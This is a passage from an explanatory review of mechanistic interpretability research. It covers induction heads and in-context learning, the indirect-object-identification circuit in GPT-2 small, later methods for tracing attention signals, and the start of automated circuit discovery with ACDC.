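where ‖ ‖_F is the Frobenius norm. In the diagram they first published, the only notable scores were for K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and the second-layer heads were the induction heads.

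That diagram was wrong. To save computation, the group's software reordered the matrices in each product, which doesn't change the eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. The software had therefore measured how far an induction head's query uses the same directions that the earlier head writes to. Induction heads score highly on this measure, while most other kinds of composition don't show up. The corrected diagram still has strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also has more composition elsewhere. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

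Elhage and colleagues also ran a behavioural test that didn't depend on these scores. They gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, yet the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current token.

They also checked the signs of the eigenvalues in both circuits. Positive eigenvalues in the OV table, W_U W_OV2 W_E, indicate that a head tends to copy. Positive eigenvalues in the K-composition table, W_E^T W_QK2 W_OV1 W_E, indicate that tokens tend to match themselves. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both. This evidence was partly independent of the large K-composition that had led the group to pick out these heads, because a large product could just as well have had negative eigenvalues, and K-composition does not measure the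 OV circuit.

The test with frozen attention patterns showed that virtual attention heads added little to this model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues saved each head's output in one run and added it to the residual stream in the next, so that each further run restored the paths through one more head. They needed this method because no single activation holds a virtual head's output, so they couldn't just set it to zero. Among the paths through a single head, those through second-layer heads mattered most. This fits the account of induction, because the frozen patterns preserve the effect of K-composition. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens and only needed to copy them.

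A replication gives a better idea of how complete the account is. In a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention scores of similar heads with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99 per cent of the performance lost from ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and the first token recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches on two tokens, as in [A][B][C] … [A][B] → [C], recovered another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter of this head's contribution unexplained.

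### A sudden change during training

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads also matter in larger models, and in particular whether they explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to make better predictions without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

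The weights of large models with MLP layers are hard to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tracked 34 models through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was 1 or 2 per cent of the way through. In the same window, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

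The predictions changed as expected if the models had learned induction. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, one model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys" when the phrase recurred. But it became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues made six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The table gives the kind of evidence behind each.

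| Argument | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Correlational | Correlational |
| An architecture that makes induction easier shifts both | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Not used | A few examples |
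| The known mechanism could extend to abstract matching | Mechanistic | Mechanistic, but only for some contribution |
| Measurements look similar in small and large models | Basis for comparison | Analogy |

The second argument rests on a modified architecture in which each head can mix the previous position's key into the current one:

new key at j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a number the head learns, and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. With this change, a head can get information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual. The experiment shows that induction is enough to produce the improvement, though larger models could achieve it in other ways.

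The ablations are stronger evidence. The researchers removed one head's output at a time while keeping the attention patterns of later heads unchanged. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. However, they didn't ablate heads in their large models, where the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational. For the fourth argument, they found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also helped translate between languages, which suggests that these heads match on meaning as well as on exact tokens.

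A large model has room for many kinds of composition between heads, and in the alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling, these all form in the same window. Induction heads would then be the easiest to detect, but not necessarily the most important.

### What has to form first?

The abrupt change is puzzling if each head learns gradually. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this change in a two-layer attention-only model. Each input had two pictures of handwritten characters with random labels, then a repeat of one of the pictures, and the model had to give the repeated picture's label. At first the model learned only to pick one of the two labels in the input, so it was right half the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

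They trained further models in which they fixed parts of the circuit in their ideal form from the start, a method they call clamping. Perfect attention to the previous token hardly changed the jump. Supplying the whole first-layer computation shortened it from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. By clamping different combinations, they identified three parts that each improve smoothly when the other two are in place:

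- the first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward
- the induction head matches its query to the right key
- the induction head copies the label to the output

They found no fixed order in which the parts must form. Their explanation is that the parts depend on each other like factors in a product. If the output is a × b × c and all three are close to zero, a small increase in any one has almost no effect, so training barely changes it. Progress is slow until all three have grown a little, then speeds up sharply.

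This also explains why different changes to the data delay induction for different reasons. When the data had more kinds of character, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying, and the reverse was true when the data had more labels.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) worked out how the process starts. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A model can predict well on a new chain by attending to earlier copies of the current state and averaging the states that came next, which is what an induction head does. Before these heads formed, the models based their predictions on how often each state occurred overall.

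In a simplified model with no MLP layers, two numbers account for most of the change. One, δ, measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and the other, β, measures how strongly the second layer matches the current state to what the first layer wrote. A rough calculation suggests that neither helps without the other. Gibson and colleagues found that each in fact has a slight advantage of its own:

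- Before the first layer focuses on the previous state, it averages over all earlier states. If state B often follows state A, the average at B contains slightly more of A than usual. Matching against these averages is therefore already a little useful, so β grows.
- In the chains they used, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to be the one before the current state. This rewards attention to the previous state, so δ grows.

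For sequences of length N, β initially grows at a rate proportional to (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) / N, and δ at a rate proportional to 1/N. Matching (β) therefore tends to get ahead of previous-token attention (δ) in long sequences, though the circuit works well only once both are strong. An experiment tested the theory by replacing the second-to-last state with a random one, which removes the direct advantage of δ. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time rather than linearly.

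The theory predicts that the time until induction appears grows roughly as N / log N when the model trains only on the last prediction in each sequence. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) used a different task and a modified transformer, and found that this time grows with the square of the context length. Timing seems to depend heavily on the set-up, so neither formula can be relied on to predict when induction heads will form in a large language model.

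Training doesn't always produce induction heads. When Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on fewer than about 94 different chains, the models memorised the chains instead. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention roughly doubled the threshold, which suggests that memorisation and induction compete and that the faster one wins. With between about 94 and 7,000 chains, the models formed induction heads first but could memorise the chains later.

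One of the memorising circuits also adapts to the text, by spreading its second-layer attention over the whole sequence and averaging information about neighbouring pairs of states. This produces a vector that identifies which known chain the sequence comes from, and the last MLP layer uses it to predict the next state. When the researchers patched this vector from one sequence into another, the model predicted according to the first sequence's chain.

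### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a narrower role for induction heads than Olsson and colleagues proposed. They explain how models repeat earlier text and account for much of the drop in loss over a long passage. They seem to matter less for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:".

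An induction head can't easily solve this example, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose combined output represents the task. It reports that these heads attend most strongly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, but some of them don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. Adding the heads' combined output to a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

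Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. Even so, function-vector heads tended to have high induction scores, and induction heads to have high function-vector scores. Removing the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

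To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still reduced it considerably. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had the larger effect on the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the disagreement with earlier work therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both few-shot accuracy and this difference in loss. Model size also matters, since both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model.

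Induction heads might still be necessary as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjectured that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

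Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a version of this idea by discouraging induction throughout training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one, they excluded a token from the training loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the context, which removed 31.7 per cent of all tokens from the loss. By the end of training, this model was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the choice of tokens caused the drop.

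The two models did about equally well on 34 few-shot tasks that call for more than copying, with average accuracies of 19.5 per cent for the altered model and 20.6 for the ordinary one. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts whose examples happened to contain the right answer, the altered model did better, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1. It also developed function-vector heads without the usual sudden change in training, so this kind of learning doesn't require that change. However, the altered model still had some weaker induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could do without them entirely.

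Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short repeated sequences to the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This made induction heads more active but didn't reliably improve few-shot performance, which also weakens the evidence for a link between the two.

However, when Sabry and Belz removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, in-context learning suffered more than when they removed random heads, and the relative damage was greatest in models trained only on natural text. They conclude that the extra training produced more redundant induction heads, while ordinary training left the model relying more on fewer heads. Because they compared induction heads with random ones, some of the damage may have come from removing heads that also carry function vectors, an overlap that Yin and Steinhardt had tried to exclude.

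## Indirect object identification: a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small

Induction heads can help with tasks other than continuing a sequence. In GPT-2 small, two of them help the model complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They believed their work was the largest end-to-end attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model, and many later studies of circuits use the same task. Some of these studies have revised the explanation of what information passes between the heads, and found that the circuit varies from prompt to prompt.

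### The task and its measure

Mary is the indirect object of the second clause (IO for short), and John is its subject (S). S1 and S2 are the positions of the subject's first and second mentions, and END is the position of the last token, "to". One way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues generated test sentences by filling 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. The indirect object can come first, as in the example above, or second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers call the first order ABBA and the second BABA, where A is the indirect object and B the subject.

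The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, such as the model's general tendency to predict a name after "gave a drink to". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject. The model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3 per cent of sentences. The indirect object's average probability was 49 per cent, since the sentence can also continue with other words, such as "the".

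### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for everything downstream. If the logits change, the head may have affected them directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. Path patching needs a counterfactual version of each sentence. They used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in these "ABC" sentences, so they have no single right answer.

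To measure the effect of a head h on a receiver R, such as the queries of a later head or the final residual stream:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the ABC sentence, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, replacing the output of h with its ABC value and holding every other head at its original value. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisation recompute.
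3. Record the value that R takes in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more, set R to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute as usual.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

Because the other heads stay fixed in step 2, a change in h can reach R only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They worked backwards from the logits, looking at each stage for earlier heads that affected the ones they had already found.

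They also used the ABC sentences for mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over ABC sentences from the same template. Averaging over the original sentences would have worked poorly because each of them repeats a name, so the average would still contain the information that a name had occurred twice.

### Name-movers: the heads that write the answer

Path patching to the logits singled out five heads. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. (The first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero.)

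At END, the first three heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. Wang and colleagues tested the heads' OV circuits separately from their attention patterns. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by W_OV and then by W_U, which shows which logits a head would raise if it attended only to that name. For all three heads, the name itself was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They therefore called the three heads name movers.

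A name-mover's OV circuit would copy "John" as readily as "Mary", so the right answer depends on the QK circuit directing attention to the name that occurs once.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When the sign of W_OV was reversed, they passed the same copying test 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name-movers and speculated that they make the model less confident, which limits the penalty when it is wrong. A later account calls them copy-suppression heads.

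### S-inhibition heads: steering the name-movers

Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that influence the name-movers' attention. They concentrated on the queries at END. They expected the keys to matter less because the indirect object comes so early in the sentence that its position probably holds little task-specific information.

Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect through the name-movers' queries. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name-movers paid more attention to S1 and less to the indirect object. The researchers named them S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce attention to the subject. This is Q-composition, since the S-inhibition heads' output at END feeds into the name-movers' queries.

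The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, but their output also depends on the position of S1. Since they don't attend to S1 directly, they must get this information from heads that have already written it at S2.

### Finding the repeated name

Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified two pairs of heads that act at S2 and feed the S-inhibition heads by V-composition.

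Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads and found that they also attend strongly to an earlier copy of the current token when the input is random tokens.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads and attend from S2 to the token after S1. They rely on previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 through K-composition, as in the two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues also reported evidence of induction by Q-composition in GPT-2, but on this task path patching into the induction heads' queries had no significant effect.

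An induction head ordinarily raises the logit of the word it attends to, which is "went" in the ABBA example. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use its output as a pointer to where the subject first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes that position.

Three more heads act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which is another case of K-composition. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads, but their attention is more diffuse. They may amplify the position information that the other heads write.

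| Heads | Attend from → to | Output feeds | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | after S1 → S1 | induction heads' keys | K-composition |
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | S-inhibition heads' values | V-composition |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 | S2 → after S1 | S-inhibition heads' values | V-composition |
| Diffuse versions of these: 0.10, 5.8, 5.9 | S2 → S1 or after S1 | S-inhibition heads' keys | K-composition |
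| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | name-movers' queries | Q-composition |
| Name-movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | logits | direct |
| Negative name-movers: 10.7, 11.10 | END → IO | logits, with opposite sign | direct |

The remaining eight heads are backups for the name-movers.

The formulas for composition show how the main links fit together. Let D be a duplicate-token head, I an S-inhibition head and N a name-mover. D writes A^D W_OV^D x_S1 at S2, where A^D is its attention weight from S2 to S1. I attends to S2 with weight A^I and moves this vector to END. Leaving out layer normalisation and all other paths, N's score for attending from END to position k therefore gains the term

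A^I A^D (W_OV^I W_OV^D x_S1)^T W_QK^N x_k / sqrt(d_head)

The circuit works only if this term is lower at S1 than at the indirect object. D and I together form a virtual attention head that moves information from S1 to END, which neither head does alone.

The evidence for these roles is mostly behavioural. Wang and colleagues did not check from the weights that the duplicate-token heads' QK circuits match identical tokens, or that their OV circuits copy position information. They also left the MLP layers out of the circuit but kept them intact. Ablating the first MLP layer alone reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any other single MLP layer did little damage, but ablating all the others together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task without the MLP layers.

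### Two signals: which name, and where it was

The S-inhibition heads could reduce the name-movers' attention to the subject in two ways. They could send a token signal, which carries the subject's identity, so that the name-movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears. Or they could send a position signal, which carries the location of S1, so that the name-movers attend less to that location whatever name is there.

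In an ordinary sentence, both signals favour the same answer. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those into the original. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the alterations work like this:

- "When John and Mary …, John gave" keeps the repeated name but moves its first mention to the other position.
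- "When John and Mary …, Mary gave" keeps the position but changes the repeated name.
- "When Mary and John …, Mary gave" changes both.

Two more versions used unrelated names, which makes the token signal uninformative. The table gives the logit difference after patching.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
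| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary", although the sentence it is reading has not changed. Wang and colleagues summarised the six results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 p + 0.99 t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed token signal. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the token signal. The formula's average error is about 7 per cent of the original logit difference. It is slightly too low in all six cases, so adding a constant of about 0.3 would remove most of the error. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this formula as its causal model of the task.

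A similar experiment located the source of the position signal. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with a reversed position signal caused at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. These heads evidently supply the position signal but not the token signal. The S-inhibition heads could take the token signal directly from S2, where the subject's name appears.

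### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether the circuit as a whole explains the behaviour, because a plausible account of each head doesn't guarantee that it does. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and F(C) the average logit difference when all heads outside the circuit C are mean-ablated. C∖K is the circuit with a set of heads K removed, and M∖K is the model with the same heads removed.

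- **Faithfulness**: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness**: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality**: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The circuit was fairly faithful to the full model. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87 per cent of the model's performance.

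Completeness is a harder test, and it matters when a model has redundant parts. Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each do a task alone. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect score for faithfulness. But if the researcher then removed that circuit from both the model and the explanation, the model would still do the task, while the explanation would have nothing left.

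Checking every subset of the 26 heads would take too long, so Wang and colleagues sampled some. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the two still performed similarly. They then searched greedily for large mismatches, adding one head at a time to the removed set K. The search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes; one contained two name-movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

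They also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name-movers or the three diffuse heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it scored better on faithfulness than the 26-head circuit. However, removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was far from complete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the less complete explanation. Both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

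All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some only narrowly. With the other three induction-type heads already removed, removing head 5.5 reduced the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. With the other name-movers and the negative heads already removed, removing backup head 9.0 reduced it only from 0.45 to 0.41. This drop, about 1 per cent of the full model's logit difference, was roughly the smallest for any head.

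### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the model to fail. They ran path patching again on the ablated model and found that other heads had taken over writing the answer.

The eight strongest heads that had no other role in the circuit are called backup name-movers. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name-movers even in the intact model. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the subject, and one attends to S2. The choice of eight depended on an arbitrary threshold, but changing the threshold made little difference to the circuit's performance.

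The backups account for only part of the recovery. Some of it came from the negative name-movers, which reduced the score of "Mary" by less after the ablation. One of them, head 10.7, even began to increase it.

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. The three name-movers would seem almost irrelevant from this ablation alone, although they contribute most of the answer in normal operation. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might be the cause, but did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that can work without them.

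### Sentences that mislead the model

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the original sentences.

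When the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead, the model predicted the wrong name only 0.4 per cent of the time, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

The circuit therefore led to a correct but modest prediction about new inputs, since someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing anything about the heads. The circuit also doesn't fully explain the errors. In these sentences, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of the indirect object as well as to S2, which the original analysis didn't cover.

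### The position signal depends on "and"

Wang and colleagues expected the position signal to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2. They had found that lengthening the sentence's introduction made no difference, which ruled out the absolute position of the names but not the distance between them.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) suggested a different answer, that the model tracks which side of "and" the subject was on. They trained sparse autoencoders on the combined outputs of all the heads in each attention layer of GPT-2 small. In layer 5, which contains one of the induction heads, they ablated features one at a time and found three whose ablation noticeably reduced the logit difference. All three features responded to repeated words, and which one was active depended on whether the word's earlier mention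 came before or after "and".

They tested the idea without the autoencoders. In one experiment, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2 with those from an altered sentence, which had different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the two mentions of the subject. These changes shifted the names' absolute positions and the distance between S1 and S2, but kept the subject on the same side of "and". The model retained 93 per cent of its logit difference, on a scale where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0 per cent.

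The second experiment changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model retained just 43 per cent. This change should have had little effect if the signal had encoded only whether the subject was the first or second name. The remaining 43 per cent suggests either that "alongside" partly serves the same purpose as "and" or that these layers carry other useful information.

The result also helps explain the role of the induction heads. They attend to the token after S1, which is "and" whenever the subject comes first. Their attention pattern alone would have looked like ordinary induction, so their contribution to this task became clear only from an analysis of their output.

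### Tracing signals through W_QK

Because the ABC sentences have the same verbs and grammar as the originals, path patching would largely miss a head that attends to "gave". Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that doesn't need counterfactual sentences. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

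W_QK = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i^T

The u_i are directions at right angles to each other, as are the v_i, and each σ_i is a non-negative number. Substituting this into the formula for the attention score gives

score = Σ_i σ_i (u_i · x_q) (v_i · x_k) / sqrt(d_head)

Each term is large and positive when the attending position has a strong component along u_i and the attended position has a matching one along v_i. In GPT-2 small, every head has 64 such terms. (The model also adds constant biases to its queries and keys, which the method handles by giving each input vector an extra coordinate fixed at 1.)

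Franco and Crovella found that a few terms usually account for a high score. They discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, and typically had 20 or fewer left, often just two or three. The number of terms also fits what the heads do. Previous-token head 4.11 relies mainly on one term, while duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. For name-mover 9.9, the strength of the residual stream along the important key-side directions clearly separates names from other words. Its keys therefore mark possible answers, and its queries help choose between them.

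The tracing method measures how much each earlier head wrote along the important directions, keeps the smallest group of heads that supplied at least 70 per cent of the total, and repeats the process for those heads. It follows a head only if that head gave more than half of its attention to a single token other than the first token. The trace needs only one ordinary run of the model for each prompt.

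Starting from the three name-movers on 256 prompts, the trace revealed several things that the original circuit lacks:

- Head 2.8 attends to the verb of giving and feeds both previous-token head 4.11 and S-inhibition head 8.6.
- Head 4.3 attends to the final preposition and the word before it.
- Some early heads write features at the indirect object that later help the name-movers' keys. Wang and colleagues had not investigated this side of the name-movers' attention.
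- The S-inhibition heads and name-movers in layers 7 to 9 form a lattice of parallel routes, which shows where some of the circuit's redundancy lies.

The connections were tested by subtracting a signal from the residual stream or adding more of it. Removing the signal lowered the logit difference for almost all the connections tested, and strengthening it raised the difference, even though the changes were tiny and the altered vectors usually pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before.

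Agreement with the original circuit was only moderate. Keeping just the most frequent connections left 21 heads, 11 of which were in the circuit of Wang and colleagues (a precision of 0.52). Only 16 of the original heads could have appeared in a trace that began at the name-movers, so the recall was 0.69. The original circuit is not a complete list of the heads involved, however, so some of the ten extra heads may belong in it. The methods also differ in that path patching measures effects on the answer, while this trace measures effects on attention.

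### Different circuits for different prompts

A head can write along an important direction without being the reason that a later head attends where it does. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, addressed this with a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). For a head that attends to a certain token, ACC searches for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions, without which the head would not have attended to that token. To simplify the calculation, ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure, which is the score for the attended token minus the average score for all the others. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their poster on the method, calls this measure relative attention.

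In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refined the method into ACC++, which works with the actual attention weights. On the query side, it proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Split the residual stream at the attending position into the outputs of all earlier components, including the MLP layers.
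3. Treat each component's output along each direction u_i as a separate candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
5. Remove the candidates in order, starting with the largest contribution, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates become connections in the circuit. The key side works the same way with the directions v_i, except that the method removes a candidate from every available position at once to account for competition between positions in the softmax. For this task, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head spread its attention evenly.

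ACC++ produces much smaller circuits than ACC. In GPT-2 small, the average circuit for one prompt shrank from 205 nodes and 639 connections to 85 nodes and 154 connections. A node here is a component at a particular token, so these counts aren't comparable with the original 26 heads. Most of the signals used only one direction. In Gemma-2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215.

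Franco and colleagues then compared circuits across 3,000 prompts, leaving out those the model got wrong. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA sentences and one for BABA. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped by the wording of the sentence, and in Gemma-2 2B neither grouping was clear. Averaging over prompts, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore blend different mechanisms into one.

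Name-mover 9.9 appears in both of the GPT-2 groups, but the signals reaching its queries point in partly opposite directions. In the BABA sentence "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", so the name-mover's query matches the key at "Kelly". The S-inhibition head's signal therefore matches the right answer here, as well as steering attention away from the subject. In ABBA sentences the indirect object is not the second item, and the circuit relies on more general features of sentence structure. This agrees well with Kissane and colleagues' finding that the model tracks which side of "and" a name was on.

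In both example circuits, the traces also show five MLP layers marking the indirect object as a proper noun. A matching signal at the final "to" then makes name-movers 9.9 and 10.0 attend more to the indirect object.

These descriptions of signals are less certain than the connections. A language model wrote each description after reading the 40 texts where the signal was strongest, then judged whether it fitted strong examples better than random ones. By this test, 63 per cent of signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. A description could pass without being complete or precise. ACC++ also doesn't trace signals back through MLP layers, so it can identify an MLP layer that wrote a signal but not what caused it to do so.

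Franco and colleagues extended the comparison to English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task in mGPT, a multilingual model. The model mostly used the same heads and MLP layers in all four languages, but some signals between them were specific to one language. The Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapped the most. Across the six pairs of languages, the distance between circuits correlated strongly with differences in syntax (0.83) and with how distantly the languages are related (0.88), though six pairs are too few to establish a general pattern.

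## Automated search for circuits first found by hand

Wang and colleagues found the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit by hand, and finding circuits this way means repeating the work for every new behaviour. Since 2023, researchers have automated much of the search. The automated methods are faster and find many of the same heads as manual search, but two runs on the same task can return circuits with few connections in common.

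### The search problem

These methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the embedding, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the logits. Each node has an edge to every later node through the residual stream. If each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 end at a head.

The aim is to find the smallest subgraph that preserves the behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. There are 2^32,491 possible subgraphs, so no method can check them all.

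*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes a workflow that many circuit studies share. The researcher chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it, decides what counts as a node, and then patches activations to remove the edges that don't matter. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates only the patching, so a person still has to work out what the remaining heads do.

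### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC needs prompts that show the behaviour, matching corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with the whole graph and visit the nodes in order, from the logits back to the embedding.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what passes along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the output with the full model's, using the KL divergence. This measure is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
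4. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.

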